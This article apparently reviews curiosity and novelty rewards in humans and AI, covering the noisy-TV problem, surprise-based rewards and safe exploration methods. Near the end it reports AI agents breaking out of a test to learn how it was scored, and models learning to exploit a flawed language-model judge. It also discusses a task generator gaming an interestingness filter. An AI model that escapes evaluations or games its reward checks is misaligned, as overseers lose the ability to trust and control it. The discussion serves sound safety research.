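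The studies agree that no single amount of surprise is best for all music. In *From Prediction to Pleasure* (Divarco, 2026), 100 people chose between melodies in a brain scanner. Their preferred level of surprise shifted with uncertainty, and activity in the right anterior superior temporal gyrus, a region involved in hearing, followed the same pattern. *Context changes judgments of liking and predictability for melodies* (2023) reports that listeners' ratings can also shift with the other melodies they hear, although the inverted U remains.

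### What happens after seven hearings?

Repetition should be a good test of the learning account. After a few hearings, listeners have little left to learn from a simple melody but may only be starting to make sense of a complex one. The peak in preference should therefore move towards more complex melodies.

Gold and colleagues played 12 of their excerpts seven times each to 27 new listeners. Liking fell with repetition, but they found no sign that the peak had moved. This is some evidence against the learning account, but it isn't decisive, because a small study can easily miss a modest shift and seven hearings may be too few to learn a difficult melody.

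*Generating New Musical Preferences From Multilevel Mapping of Predictions to Reward* describes nine studies in which 1,185 adults heard melodies in an invented musical scale and learned to like the more frequent ones that followed its structure. In Schmidhuber's terms, this looks more like an increase in beauty than in interest, because a melody takes fewer bits to remember as it becomes familiar. The paper concludes that both exposure and prediction errors affected liking.

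### People can be distracted by randomness too

The strongest evidence against a pure learning account comes from an experiment modelled on the noisy TV. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 57 adults who moved through a network of pictures. Each picture had three buttons that led to other pictures. Six pictures formed a path to a goal with a cash reward, and two others were traps that delayed the participant.

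One button on the fourth picture led off the path to a collection of 50 pictures. There, two of the three buttons jumped to a random picture in the collection, and the third always led back to the path. The random jumps never led to a goal.

Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the path led to the same one almost every time. For some participants this goal was worth 2 francs, and for others 3 or 4.

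People who had found the 2-franc goal had good reason to keep looking for a better one. But they searched for just as long in the later rounds, even though they could have worked out that the random pictures led nowhere. People who had found the 4-franc goal had nothing better to look for and spent less time among the random pictures, but some still kept going back.

The participants weren't simply lost, since 30 of the 57 correctly reconstructed the whole route to the last picture before the goal when they drew a map afterwards.

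Modirshanechi and colleagues compared four models of these choices, in which people seek novelty, information gain, surprise or only the cash. The novelty model, in which people prefer the pictures they have seen least often, fitted best. By the fifth round, it correctly predicted more than 60% of individual choices, compared with 33% for guessing. The information-gain model came second. Its reward would have faded as people learned how the random pictures worked.

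The models have about 30 adjustable parameters, and the researchers treat the best model as a summary of people's behaviour that may not describe how they think. Participants may also have been attracted more by the pictures than by the randomness. After 50 random jumps, a participant would have seen only about 32 of the 50 pictures, so there would still be new ones to find. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would watch static. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the experiment to changing channels or scrolling through endless videos on social media.

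People's aims probably matter too. An earlier experiment in *Novelty is not surprise* also found that novelty explained people's exploration best when they were looking for a goal. The paper suggests that people might seek uncertainty instead if their task were to draw an accurate map.

### Interest, liking and learning

People's interest in something depends partly on whether they expect to understand it. The psychologist Paul Silvia argued in 2005 that people find something interesting when it seems new or complex and they feel able to make sense of it. In one of his experiments, people read an abstract poem, and those who received a hint about its meaning found it more interesting. The poem was the same with or without the hint, so measuring the poem's novelty alone would not predict the difference.

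Interest can grow with surprise even where liking falls. Omigie and Ricci stopped melodies at various points and asked one group of listeners how curious they were about what came next, while another group rated how much they enjoyed the music. Curiosity was higher after more surprising notes, especially when the melody had been highly predictable. This fits Berlyne's results with complex patterns.

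Liking is also a poor measure of how much people learn. In *Music predictability and liking enhance pupil dilation and promote motor learning* (2019), people without musical training liked moderately predictable melodies best. But among melodies they liked moderately, they learned predictable ones better than unpredictable ones. They learned their favorite melodies even better, including unpredictable ones. So liking a melody may help people learn it without showing which melody is easiest to learn.

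Of the three, learning is the easiest to copy in a machine objective, because a program can test whether its predictions have improved on new data. The result depends on the program's own abilities, so the preferred difficulty changes as it learns, and the designer doesn't have to choose a number of bits of surprise in advance. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, recommend rewarding the size of any change in performance, whether up or down. An agent would then also return to a task it had become worse at.

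A machine can copy interest only in part. To do so, it would need to forecast how much it could learn from something before spending time on it. Schmidhuber's 1991 system did this with a second network that learned to predict how much the first would change. Such a forecast can stand in for the sense of being able to understand that Silvia describes, but it doesn't include a person's reasons for caring about a subject.

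To copy what people like, a machine has to predict their ratings, which depend on the listener, the context and what the listener has heard before. That may be worthwhile for a program that writes music. An exploring agent that imitated human choices would pick up some human weaknesses, including the habit of going back to random pictures after finding the best reward.

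## Does rewarding only moderate surprise stop the exploits?

A designer can write the inverted U into a reward, so that the reward rises with surprise up to a chosen level and then falls. An agent would then get little reward for watching static or writing gibberish, because both are too surprising. Sun and colleagues recommend building artificial curiosity on Berlyne's curve, and repeat two principles that earlier researchers based on it: avoid boredom and avoid anxiety. A few systems already use such a curve or something close to it. But the curve only discourages noise that is too strong, so an agent can still get stuck on weaker noise.

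### Curious design agents

*Novelty-Seeking Multi-Agent Systems* describes an agent that Rob Saunders and John Gero built in 2001 to search for new drawings made by a spirograph, a device that traces looping curves. The agent sorted drawings with a self-organising map, a neural network whose cells each come to store a typical image. A new drawing's novelty was its pixel-by-pixel difference from the image in the best-matching cell. If a drawing of 10,000 black or white pixels differed from that image in 300 of them, its novelty would be 3%. When the agent found more novelty, it made smaller changes to the spirograph's settings, so it spent longer in regions where the drawings varied most.

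A second experiment used the inverted U. A society of agents looked for novelty in images evolved by a genetic program. Each agent preferred images at a certain level of novelty, and some agents were more curious than others. An agent whose preference peaked at 10% would rate the 3% drawing low because it was too familiar. It would also rate static low because static differs from any stored black-and-white image in about half its pixels, which is too novel.

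The spirograph agent did concentrate on the more varied drawings. But a spirograph always draws the same picture from the same settings, so the experiment contained no random noise that could have trapped the agent.

### Art that fits no style

*CAN* (Elgammal, Liu and colleagues, 2017) applies Berlyne's theory to an image generator. It also uses Martindale's idea that artists must keep making their work more exciting because audiences get used to it, but make each increase as small as possible.

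Their Creative Adversarial Network contains two networks that train against each other. The discriminator sees about 75,000 paintings labelled with 25 styles, and learns to tell real paintings from generated images and one style from another. The generator never sees a painting. It earns a better score when the discriminator accepts its image as art, and a worse one when the discriminator can tell which style the image belongs to. The penalty for a recognisable style is

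penalty = −Σ [ (1/K) · log p_k + (1 − 1/K) · log(1 − p_k) ]

where K is the number of styles and p_k is the probability that the discriminator gives to style k. If it gives all 25 styles a probability of 4%, the penalty is 4.2, the lowest possible. If it is 99% sure that the image is Impressionist and divides the rest evenly, the penalty is 11.9.

This formula rewards the generator most when the style is as ambiguous as possible, rather than at a moderate level. Only the discriminator's classification of images as art or not art limits how strange they become. Elgammal and colleagues expected the two pressures to balance at a moderate level of novelty, but they did not set or measure that level.

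They compared the results with images from an ordinary generative adversarial network (GAN), trained only to make images that pass as art, and with two sets of paintings by artists. People recruited online judged each image. The last two columns come from the second survey and use a scale from 1 to 5.

| Images | Judged to be by an artist, first survey | Same question, second survey | Liking | Novelty |
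|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Adversarial Network | 53% | 75% | 3.30 | 3.27 |
| Ordinary GAN | 35% | 65% | 3.23 | 3.08 |
| Abstract Expressionist paintings | 85% | 85% | 3.38 | 3.03 |
| Paintings from the Art Basel fair | 41% | 48% | 2.95 | 2.69 |

People took the new network's images for human work more often than the paintings from Art Basel. But the researchers had left out Art Basel paintings with clear figures or obvious brush strokes, which might have revealed a human artist, and this weakens the comparison. The percentages also depend heavily on the procedure. The figure for the same generated images rose from 53% to 75% when people rated each image in other ways before judging whether a human had made it.

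In the first survey, the ordinary GAN's images were 64 by 64 pixels instead of 256 by 256. When the images were the same size, its disadvantage shrank from 18 percentage points to 10, and people liked the two networks' images almost equally. They even rated the new network's images slightly less surprising, at 3.13 compared with 3.21.

In a better test of the penalty, art history students compared the network's images with images from a version that had learned the styles but wasn't penalized for fitting one. The students chose the images made with the penalty as more novel 59% of the time and as more appealing 60% of the time. So the penalty seems to have added novelty without making the images less attractive. To show that moderate ambiguity is best, the researchers would also have needed a version with much stronger ambiguity that people liked less.

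### A flickering light at the peak

The argument below follows from the definition of surprisal. Researchers apparently have not yet tested a hump-shaped reward against noise tuned to the reward's peak.

Let s be the average surprisal of what an agent sees, in bits. Suppose the reward is

r = 4s(1 − s)

for values of s between 0 and 1, and zero above that. The reward peaks at 1 when s is 0.5.

Now suppose a light is on in 11% of frames, independently and at random, and the agent already knows the odds. A frame with the light on has a surprisal of 3.18 bits, and a frame with it off has 0.17 bits. The average is

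0.11 × 3.18 + 0.89 × 0.17 = 0.50 bits

The table compares this light with a learnable pattern whose surprisal halves on each visit, and with a lamp that is on half the time.

| Visit | Surprisal of pattern | Reward for pattern | Reward for 11% light | Reward for 50% lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.44 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.23 | 1 | 0 |

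The curve gives no reward for the 50% lamp and would give none for a screen of static. But the pattern reaches the peak only once, on the second visit, and its total reward can never exceed 2.67. The 11% light gives a reward of 1 on every visit, forever, so its total is already higher by the third visit.

Moving the peak doesn't help. A light that is on in 3% of frames would match a peak at 0.2 bits, and one that is on in 24% of frames would match a peak at 0.8 bits. Applying the curve to each frame separately lowers the reward, but a light that is on in a quarter of frames would still earn an average of about 0.73 per frame.

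If the reward depends on average surprisal over a long period, the agent may not need to find the right light, because it can dilute stronger noise with blank frames. Alternating between the 50% lamp and a blank wall averages 0.5 bits per frame, and so does one frame of static with 200 random pixels followed by 399 blank frames.

A text generator could do the same with gibberish. Suppose its ordinary text averages 0.3 bits of surprise per token, gibberish averages 10 bits, and the reward peaks at an average of 0.5 bits. In a 1,000-token answer, about 20 tokens of gibberish would raise the average to 0.5.

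Changing the shape of the curve cannot solve this problem. On the agent's second visit, the pattern has the same surprisal as the light, so any reward calculated from surprisal alone is the same for both. To tell them apart, the agent needs to know whether the surprisal will fall with more visits. If the designer subtracts the noise floor before applying the curve, the agent earns nothing from the light.

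A more unusual reward curve has the same weakness. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) describes simulated agents that predict whether they are about to encounter something else. An agent receives a reward of 1 − p for a correct prediction, where p is its confidence, and pⁿ for a wrong one, so the reward for being wrong is largest when the agent was nearly certain. The paper compares this to a scientist who sets up an experiment to contradict a strong prediction.

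If the agent's confidence is accurate, a random event pays an average of

(1 − p)(p + pⁿ)

With n = 4, an agent that knows a coin is fair earns a reward of 0.28 per toss. It earns 0.29 from an event with a 60% chance of one outcome, and nothing from a certain event. So chance events continue to produce reward, and moderately unpredictable ones produce the most.

### A ceiling on the bonus

With a ceiling, the reward rises with surprise up to a maximum and then stays there, as in some training of language models. This stops a single huge surprise from outweighing everything else. If the ceiling is 1 bit, a frame of 200 random pixels earns a reward of 1 instead of 200.

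However, learning which of 1,024 drawers holds a key also earns 1 instead of 10. The agent then has no more reason to find the key than to watch a fair coin. A low ceiling therefore does the most harm where an agent could make a big discovery in one step.

A ceiling limits the bonus but doesn't make it shrink over time, so static still earns the maximum on every visit. An agent that discounts later rewards by 1% per step can value endless static at up to 100 times the ceiling, so the designer has to set the ceiling based on the size of the task reward and how long the agent takes to reach it.

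### A minimum standard before novelty counts

Lehman and Stanley, who had proposed novelty search, added a minimum standard to it in 2010. In nature, they argue in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, successful organisms all meet the same minimal criteria, survival and reproduction, but do so in many different ways. Their method, minimal criteria novelty search, lets a candidate reproduce only if it meets criteria that the designer has chosen:

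score = novelty if the candidate meets the criteria, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a designer is breeding walking robots and requires them to stay upright for five seconds. A robot that falls sooner scores zero, even if it falls in a completely new way. A robot that walks in small circles can still score well if no earlier robot did so, even if it gets nowhere. In two maze tasks, novelty search with this kind of requirement found solutions more consistently than ordinary novelty search or selection for performance.

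A minimum standard can exclude gibberish and broken designs if its test detects them, but faults that the test doesn't check for still get through. The maths answers with random endings passed a test of correctness, and a robot can pass a test of staying upright while it watches a flickering light.

The search loses candidates that fail the test but could have led to something better. A test that is too strict can also prevent the search from starting. If one random candidate in 1,000 passes, a starting population of 250 has a 78% chance of containing none that pass. All the scores are then zero, so the designer may first have to evolve a passing candidate by another method.

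*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) lets the standard develop along with the candidates. It evolves mazes together with the agents that navigate them, without measuring novelty. A maze survives if an agent can solve it, and an agent survives if it can solve a maze. A single run produced a wide range of mazes and successful routes, and the mazes became more complex. The designer still chooses what counts as success but doesn't have to choose how difficult the mazes should be.

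Two recent benchmarks apply a minimum standard when they evaluate language models, though neither uses it as a training reward. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) starts from a test in which the model lists words with meanings as different as possible. A random list would pass easily, so the paper adds a cue and requires the words to be more closely related to it than random words are. Models that fail drop out of the novelty ranking.

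Every model passed at every temperature setting, so the requirement excluded none of them. It is also easy to meet, because a statistical test with enough data can detect even a slight relation to the cue. The simpler models tended to combine high novelty with the least appropriate words, while the advanced ones balanced novelty and appropriateness. Ranking them by novelty alone would still favour the simpler models.

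*InnoGym* (2025) scores the novelty of AI agents' solutions to research and engineering problems from 0 to 100, based on how much each solution differs from the most similar known one. It treats high novelty as important only when performance also improves substantially. This requirement excludes solutions that are merely odd, but if used as a training reward, it would also discourage an agent from developing a new method that starts out worse than the old one.

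### Rewarding predictability

Some researchers reverse the reward and train agents to avoid surprise. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) reward an agent for reaching states that resemble those it has already seen in the same episode:

r = log p(new state)

The probability p comes from a model that the agent updates after every step. Suppose a robot can stand outside in changing weather or stay in a shelter. The reward is −0.1 in the shelter, where the model gives the next state a probability of 0.9, and −4.6 outside, where the probability is 0.01. The robot may therefore accept some surprise while it builds a shelter to face less later.

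This works well in environments that become disorderly when the agent does nothing. In Tetris, falling blocks soon fill the board unless the player clears rows. Agents trained only to avoid surprise learned to play almost perfectly, while agents rewarded for prediction error or random network distillation created increasingly varied piles of blocks and their scores got worse. In a simulation of a humanoid robot sliding towards a cliff, agents that avoided surprise braced themselves at the edge, while novelty-seeking agents learned to jump off.

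A reward for predictability stops the agent from seeking out the flickering light, since it earns more by looking at a blank wall. It can also discourage dangerous behaviour, but only when danger leads to unfamiliar states. A robot lying still after a fall, for example, would earn a high reward because its state is very predictable.

The reward also discourages exploration that would help later. In one game, enemies chased the agent through a house with a safe room at the far end. The agent didn't explore enough to find the room until Berseth and colleagues added a bonus based on visit counts. With the bonus, it learned to accept more surprise early, while it searched for the doors, so that it would face less in the safe room. Curiosity also helped the humanoid robot learn a better walk on a treadmill.

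The reward has no threshold for the designer to set, but the designer chooses what the agent can observe, which determines what can surprise it. For example, a robot with a camera but no thermometer would not be surprised by a sudden change in temperature.

### The dark room

In a quiet environment, the easiest way to avoid surprise is to do nothing. The same objection arises in neuroscience, where Karl Friston has proposed that all living things act to minimise surprise. Critics ask why animals don't find a dark room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark debate this question in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), which is written as a conversation.

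Friston replies that surprise depends on what an animal expects. An animal that has evolved to expect a rich environment would find a dark room surprising and leave as soon as it could. Cave animals, which expect darkness, stay in the dark. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* makes the same point, but treats why animals actively look for new things as a separate question.

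Thornton argues that this reply may be circular, because a theorist who can assume any expectations can count any behaviour as avoiding surprise. Friston accepts that the principle is a tautology and compares it to natural selection, in which organisms exist because they are fit and are fit because they exist. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* also defends him, but accepts that researchers must work out what is surprising for each species and individual.

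A designer can't rely on evolution to supply these expectations. Suppose an agent starts with a memory of 100 frames, of which 5 were dark. Its first dark frame has a surprisal of 4.3 bits, so it has a reason to leave the dark room. But if it stays for 1,000 frames and keeps updating its model, the probability of darkness rises to 1,005/1,100, or 0.91, and the surprisal falls to 0.13 bits, so it has little reason to leave. To prevent this, the designer would have to keep some expectations fixed.

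Berseth and colleagues tried supplying initial expectations. They gave a robot's model eight recordings of walking, each 256 steps long, then trained the robot with both a task reward and a reward for avoiding surprise. The robot learned faster and fell less often. In Tetris, they supplied a picture of a desired board, and the agent arranged blocks to resemble it. In such cases, the designer's examples determine which states the agent tries to reach.

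### Choosing between more surprise and less

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that can switch between seeking surprise and avoiding it. They first showed why neither goal works everywhere. In a maze where nothing moved, a surprise-avoiding agent stood still, while a surprise-seeking one found the exit. On a map with randomly moving butterflies, the surprise-seeking agent left the butterflies alone, while the surprise-avoiding agent caught them because that made the scene more predictable.

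At the start of each episode, the adaptive agent picks one of the two goals. It then compares the entropy of the states it visited with the entropy for an agent that acts at random:

feedback = |H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random)

If random behaviour gives an entropy of 100 bits, avoiding surprise lowers it to 70, and seeking surprise raises it to 120, the feedback is 0.3 for avoiding surprise and 0.2 for seeking it. The agent will gradually favour avoiding surprise, because doing so changes the entropy more. The designer doesn't have to choose an ideal level of surprise, since the random agent is the baseline.

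The adaptive agent learned to seek surprise in the maze and avoid it in Tetris. On a 32 by 32 map with butterflies, it avoided surprise and caught more than half of them without any reward for doing so. But on a 10 by 10 map, it sought surprise and avoided the butterflies, even though an agent acting at random caught most of them. The random agent had already made the small map fairly predictable, so the adaptive agent could change the entropy at least as much by letting the butterflies live as by catching them.

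Further tests on the large map showed the same problem. The adaptive agent avoided butterflies when they were very common, caught almost all of them when they were very rare, and alternated between the two in between. In simplified versions of Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, changing the entropy had little to do with scoring points.

Hugessen and colleagues did not test the agent with a remote-controlled television, but their formula suggests that the agent would be vulnerable to one. Suppose a random agent seldom finds the remote, so its entropy stays at about 100 bits, while an agent that seeks surprise can press the button constantly and reach 300 bits. The feedback for seeking surprise would be 2, far more than the 0.3 for avoiding it, and the adaptive agent would learn to keep changing channels.

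## What else does safe exploration require?

A reward for learning doesn't account for harm done in the process. Suppose a robot is about to step onto a ledge that it estimates has a 10% chance of collapsing. One step will show whether the ledge holds. If it holds, the robot gains 0.15 bits of information, and if it collapses, the robot gains 3.3 bits. An information-gain reward gives the robot over 20 times as much for falling as for crossing safely. The expected gain is 0.47 bits, and it would be highest, at 1 bit, if the chance of collapse were 50%.

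Methods that ignore noise would still reward a robot for finding out whether a ledge can hold it, because the ledge's strength is a fact the robot can learn. The reward in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, for example, subtracts one prediction error from another and has no term for damage. An agent that dances with skulls in a video game can start again after a mistake, but a robot may not recover from a fall. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that AI agents that broke out of a test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how it was scored. This is an example of harmful information-seeking, but it isn't evidence that a novelty reward caused the behavior.

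The designer could subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, but a large enough discovery would outweigh it. If the penalty for a fall is 20 bits, a 10% risk of falling carries an expected penalty of 2 bits, so the robot won't step onto the ledge to gain 0.47 bits. But it will if the ledge leads to a gallery of new pictures worth 200 bits each. Many researchers therefore limit harm separately from the reward.

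### A limit on expected cost

The usual way to write such a limit is a constrained Markov decision process. The agent receives a cost as well as a reward at each step, and the designer sets a budget d. The agent must then

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

Suppose each collision costs 1 and the budget is 0.1. One policy earns 50 points and collides in 5% of episodes, while another earns 80 points and collides in 20%. The agent must choose the first policy, and would still have to if the second earned a million points. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that keeping costs separate from rewards prevents agents from earning a high reward through harmful behaviour.

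The limit applies only to the average, so the same budget would allow an accident with a cost of 100 once every 1,000 episodes. Researchers also usually discount later costs, as they do rewards. With a discount of 1% per step, a collision after 300 steps counts about 5% as much as one at the start.

An agent can also satisfy the limit at the end of training after breaking it many times along the way. Wendl and colleagues require their agent to respect it in every training episode. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy learned from a simulator or from earlier data. Before each action, it adds up

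cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking this action and then following the cautious policy

If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes control. For example, an agent with a budget of 10 that has already used 4 could take an action with an estimated cost of 3, but not one with an estimated cost of 7.

To make the estimate pessimistic, the method adds a penalty for uncertainty, measured by how much several models disagree about what will happen next. The same disagreement gives the agent a bonus when it plans inside its learned model. An unfamiliar action therefore scores higher in planning but is more likely to fail the safety check. As the agent gathers data, the models agree more and the check allows actions that it used to block.

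In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the cautious policy on slightly wrong physics and then let the agent learn with the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training in all five. The researchers also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car stayed within the limit while it learned and ended up with roughly twice the cautious policy's reward.

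Wendl and colleagues prove that the limit holds with high probability, but the proof assumes a cautious policy that is actually safe, accurate estimates of uncertainty, and known bounds on how quickly costs and the environment's behaviour can change from one situation to the next. The method also resets the agent after each episode. A household robot would probably need to learn without resets and be guaranteed to avoid particular dangerous states, rather than just keep its total cost low, and both remain open problems.

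In earlier work from the same group, As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) describe ActSafe, a method that also explores where its model is uncertain while assuming the worst about safety. They prove that it finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. Wendl and colleagues point out that it ignores the task reward while exploring, so it may do the task badly until exploration ends.

All of this depends on having the right costs. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) tries to reduce violations by adding an intrinsic cost to the stated one:

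total cost = stated cost + β · intrinsic cost

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) uses experts' behavior to infer limits that nobody has written down. According to the paper, searching through all combinations of possible constraints is intractable, so such methods have to approximate. The evidence can also be ambiguous. If experts never drive across a lawn, the lawn may be forbidden, or it may not be on any route they need.

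### Exploring inside a safe region

Stronger guarantees are possible when each trial is separate, as when an engineer tests one controller setting after another. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, require every trial x to satisfy f(x) ≥ h, where f is an unknown measure of how well the trial goes and h is a safety threshold. Their method, SafeOpt, needs at least one setting that is known to be safe, and a number L that limits how fast f can change. It then adds a new setting x′ to the safe region if some setting x already in the region satisfies

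(lowest plausible value of f at x) − L · (distance from x to x′) ≥ h

Suppose doctors are testing intensities of electrical stimulation from 0 to 10. The patient's comfort must not fall below 5, and it changes by at most 1 point per unit of intensity. The doctors know that comfort is at least 8 at intensity 2, so intensities up to 5 are safe. A test at 5 then shows that comfort there is at least 7, which extends the safe region to 7. If a test at 7 shows that comfort may be as low as 5, the region stops growing. If comfort fell below 5 at intensity 8 but rose above it again at 9, the doctors would never learn that 9 is safe.

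SafeOpt selects the settings within the region that might be the best or might enlarge the region, then tests the one whose result is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every trial is safe and the search gets as close as desired to the best setting it can safely reach.

SafeOpt was tested on recorded data, including muscle responses to spinal stimulation in injured rats and film ratings. In one test, the search started from *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had given the highest rating. Without safety limits, the fourth film recommended was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the safety threshold. SafeOpt's first four recommendations were all above it. Three of them were *Star Wars*, its sequel *The Empire Strikes Back* and *Stargate*, which shows how the method stays close to what it has already tried. *Safe Controller Optimization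 for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses SafeOpt to tune the controllers of small drones, starting from settings known to be safe.

A setting can be uncertain without being a good guide to what else is safe. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, therefore choose the trial x inside the safe region that reveals most about whether some other setting z is safe:

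information gain = (uncertainty about whether z is safe) − (expected uncertainty after testing x)

Suppose z has a 50% chance of being safe, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If a test at x would change that chance to either 90% or 10%, the remaining uncertainty would be 0.47 bits and the gain 0.53 bits. A test whose result is unrelated to z's safety would gain nothing, however unpredictable that result is. The search still seeks new information, but only about where it can safely go next.

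This also protects against a mild form of the noisy-TV problem. In problems with nine and ten adjustable settings, Bottero and colleagues made measurements noisier in one half of the range than in the other. Searches that ignored the noise level got stuck near the start, while the new method explored further. In a simulated pendulum task, where "safe" meant that the pendulum never swung too fast, the method eventually identified the whole range of safe controller settings. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to also look for the best safe setting.

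The 2022 experiments used a weaker guarantee than the theory offers. The method treats a setting as safe if

(predicted value of f) − β · (standard deviation of the prediction) ≥ 0

where zero is the safety threshold. A guarantee for the whole search requires a value of β that depends on how smooth f is, which engineers rarely know. Bottero and colleagues followed common practice and set β to 2, which limits the risk of each trial separately. A setting right at the edge of the region then has about a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. With 100 such trials and independent errors, the chance of at least one violation would be 90%. Most trials are not that close to the edge, and an occasional bad film does little harm, but the risk could be unacceptable for a robot working near people.

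### Steps that cannot be undone

Another way to limit harm is to require that the agent can always go back. Sui and colleagues describe work from 2012 by Moldovan and Abbeel, who allowed only policies that can, with high probability, recover from any state they visit. In symbols, the rule is roughly

Pr(the agent can recover from every state it visits) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is a small allowed risk. A rover under this rule would not drive down a slope too steep to climb, even to see an interesting rock, unless it knew another way out. Sui and colleagues note that a policy that satisfies the rule doesn't always exist, and that the algorithms are complicated and not guaranteed to converge.

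The rule also depends on how the designer describes a state, so the designer still has to decide which changes matter. If a state is just the robot's position, a robot that smashes a vase and returns to where it started counts as having recovered. If the state includes every scratch on the floor and all the wear on the motors, the rule would allow almost no action.

A softer version charges the agent for irreversible steps:

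r = information gain − λ · (1 if the step is irreversible, otherwise 0)

With λ = 5, an agent wouldn't burn a letter to learn 1 bit about how paper burns, but it would do so to learn 10 bits. A veto is the same rule with an infinite λ. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) suggests that systems that search without a fixed goal could adopt safe exploration and penalties for an agent's impact on its surroundings.

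Neither a penalty nor a veto works if the agent can learn that a step is irreversible only by taking it. The agent must be able to judge an untried action from the results of those it has already tried, so SafeOpt assumes a safe starting point and a limit on how fast the function f can change. Sui and colleagues call the problem hopeless without any such assumptions.

These assumptions are hard to satisfy for a language model that can type commands into a computer. Nearly identical commands can have very different consequences. For example, one misplaced space in a delete command can change its target from a temporary folder to the whole disk. Doing nothing may be a safe start, but it reveals little about which commands are safe. Amayuelas and colleagues also describe a more basic open problem for agents that act through language and software tools, which is how to weigh curiosity against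 the task.

### Filtering for what people find interesting

Some systems choose their own tasks and have no fixed goal to guide them. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3 to steer such a system away from boring tasks. They gave the model a description of the game and a list of the tasks the agent already did well, and asked which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next. The hope is that a model trained on human writing has learned a sense of what is worthwhile, which nobody has managed to write as a formula.

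The filter worked well against boring variations, but the experiment didn't test it against danger, because the researchers had removed enemies and the need to find food from the game.

An interesting action can also be harmful. In *SENSEI* (2025), a vision-language model guides agents' exploration by judging how interesting images are. In one robot-arm simulation, the researchers replaced the model with handwritten rules to see how well the method could work without the model's noisy judgements. Under these rules, a scene was interesting if almost any object was moving, so knocking a block off the desk would have counted as interesting.

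In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model invents new tasks and writes the code for their environments. The system then finds the most similar tasks in its archive and runs a second check on whether the new task is different enough to be interesting. The paper compares this to researchers checking the literature before publishing an idea. The check is useful because the full archive doesn't fit into the model's context, and because judging a task is often easier than inventing one.

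Even a fairly accurate filter can accept mostly bad tasks. Suppose 1% of proposed tasks are worthwhile, and the filter accepts 90% of those and 5% of the rest. For every 1,000 proposals, it accepts 9 worthwhile tasks and about 50 others, so only about 15% of the accepted tasks are worthwhile.

Training can make this worse if the task generator is rewarded for each accepted task, because it could then earn more by exploiting the filter's mistakes. It might learn to describe a trivial task in exciting language, or to add an unusual detail that makes an old task look new. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the filter only selected tasks and the agent earned its reward by completing them, so the agent gained nothing by fooling the filter.

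*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) shows something similar in mathematics. The researchers trained models with a language-model judge as the only reward and tracked how many wrong answers the judge accepted. To check the method, they built a deliberately flawed judge that accepted any answer without the usual box around the final result. One model began to exploit the flaw at step 150 of 300, after the judge had accepted about 300 unboxed answers. In another run, the model produced only five unboxed answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw.

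The second run suggests that a flaw may be harmless if the model rarely finds it. If that is also true of interestingness filters, a reward for novelty could make them easier to exploit, because it encourages a generator to try unusual things. But judging whether a task is interesting is very different from checking a maths answer, so this is a guess.

### Search without a fixed goal

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) explain why a search without a fixed goal is hard to control. They distinguish between what the designer ultimately wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, but people have desires of their own and use birth control. A designer who rewards novelty in the hope of getting intelligence has similarly little control over what the resulting agents will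 want.

Ecoffet and colleagues give examples of people succeeding and failing to steer such processes. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest failed to control it and caused ecological havoc. The researchers also think it may be beneficial for agents to depart from what the search rewards, since much of what people value, such as art and justice, would disappear if everyone cared only about having as many children as possible. They offer few confident recommendations.

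One proposed test is to discover as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. This is stricter than the minimal criteria of novelty search, which reject a bad candidate only after testing it. Testing a bad candidate wastes a little computing time in a simulator, but a physical robot would already have crashed by the time the candidate was rejected. To pass the test, a search would have to predict which new behaviours are dangerous, and it has the least evidence about the most novel ones.

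Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that safety approval can expire. They call a system open-ended if its outputs remain both novel and learnable. Novel means that an observer who stops learning will find some later outputs harder to predict than earlier ones, and learnable means that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting them. Static fails the second condition. An output A counts as safe at time t if

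expected harm of A, given what the observer knows at time t ≤ ε

where ε is the acceptable level of harm. Suppose inspectors approve a system that designs chemicals after checking its first 100 designs. The 500th may be unlike any of those, so the approval says little about it. The argument shows that one-time testing isn't enough for such a system, but not how often later outputs are harmful. An output can be hard to predict and still be harmless.

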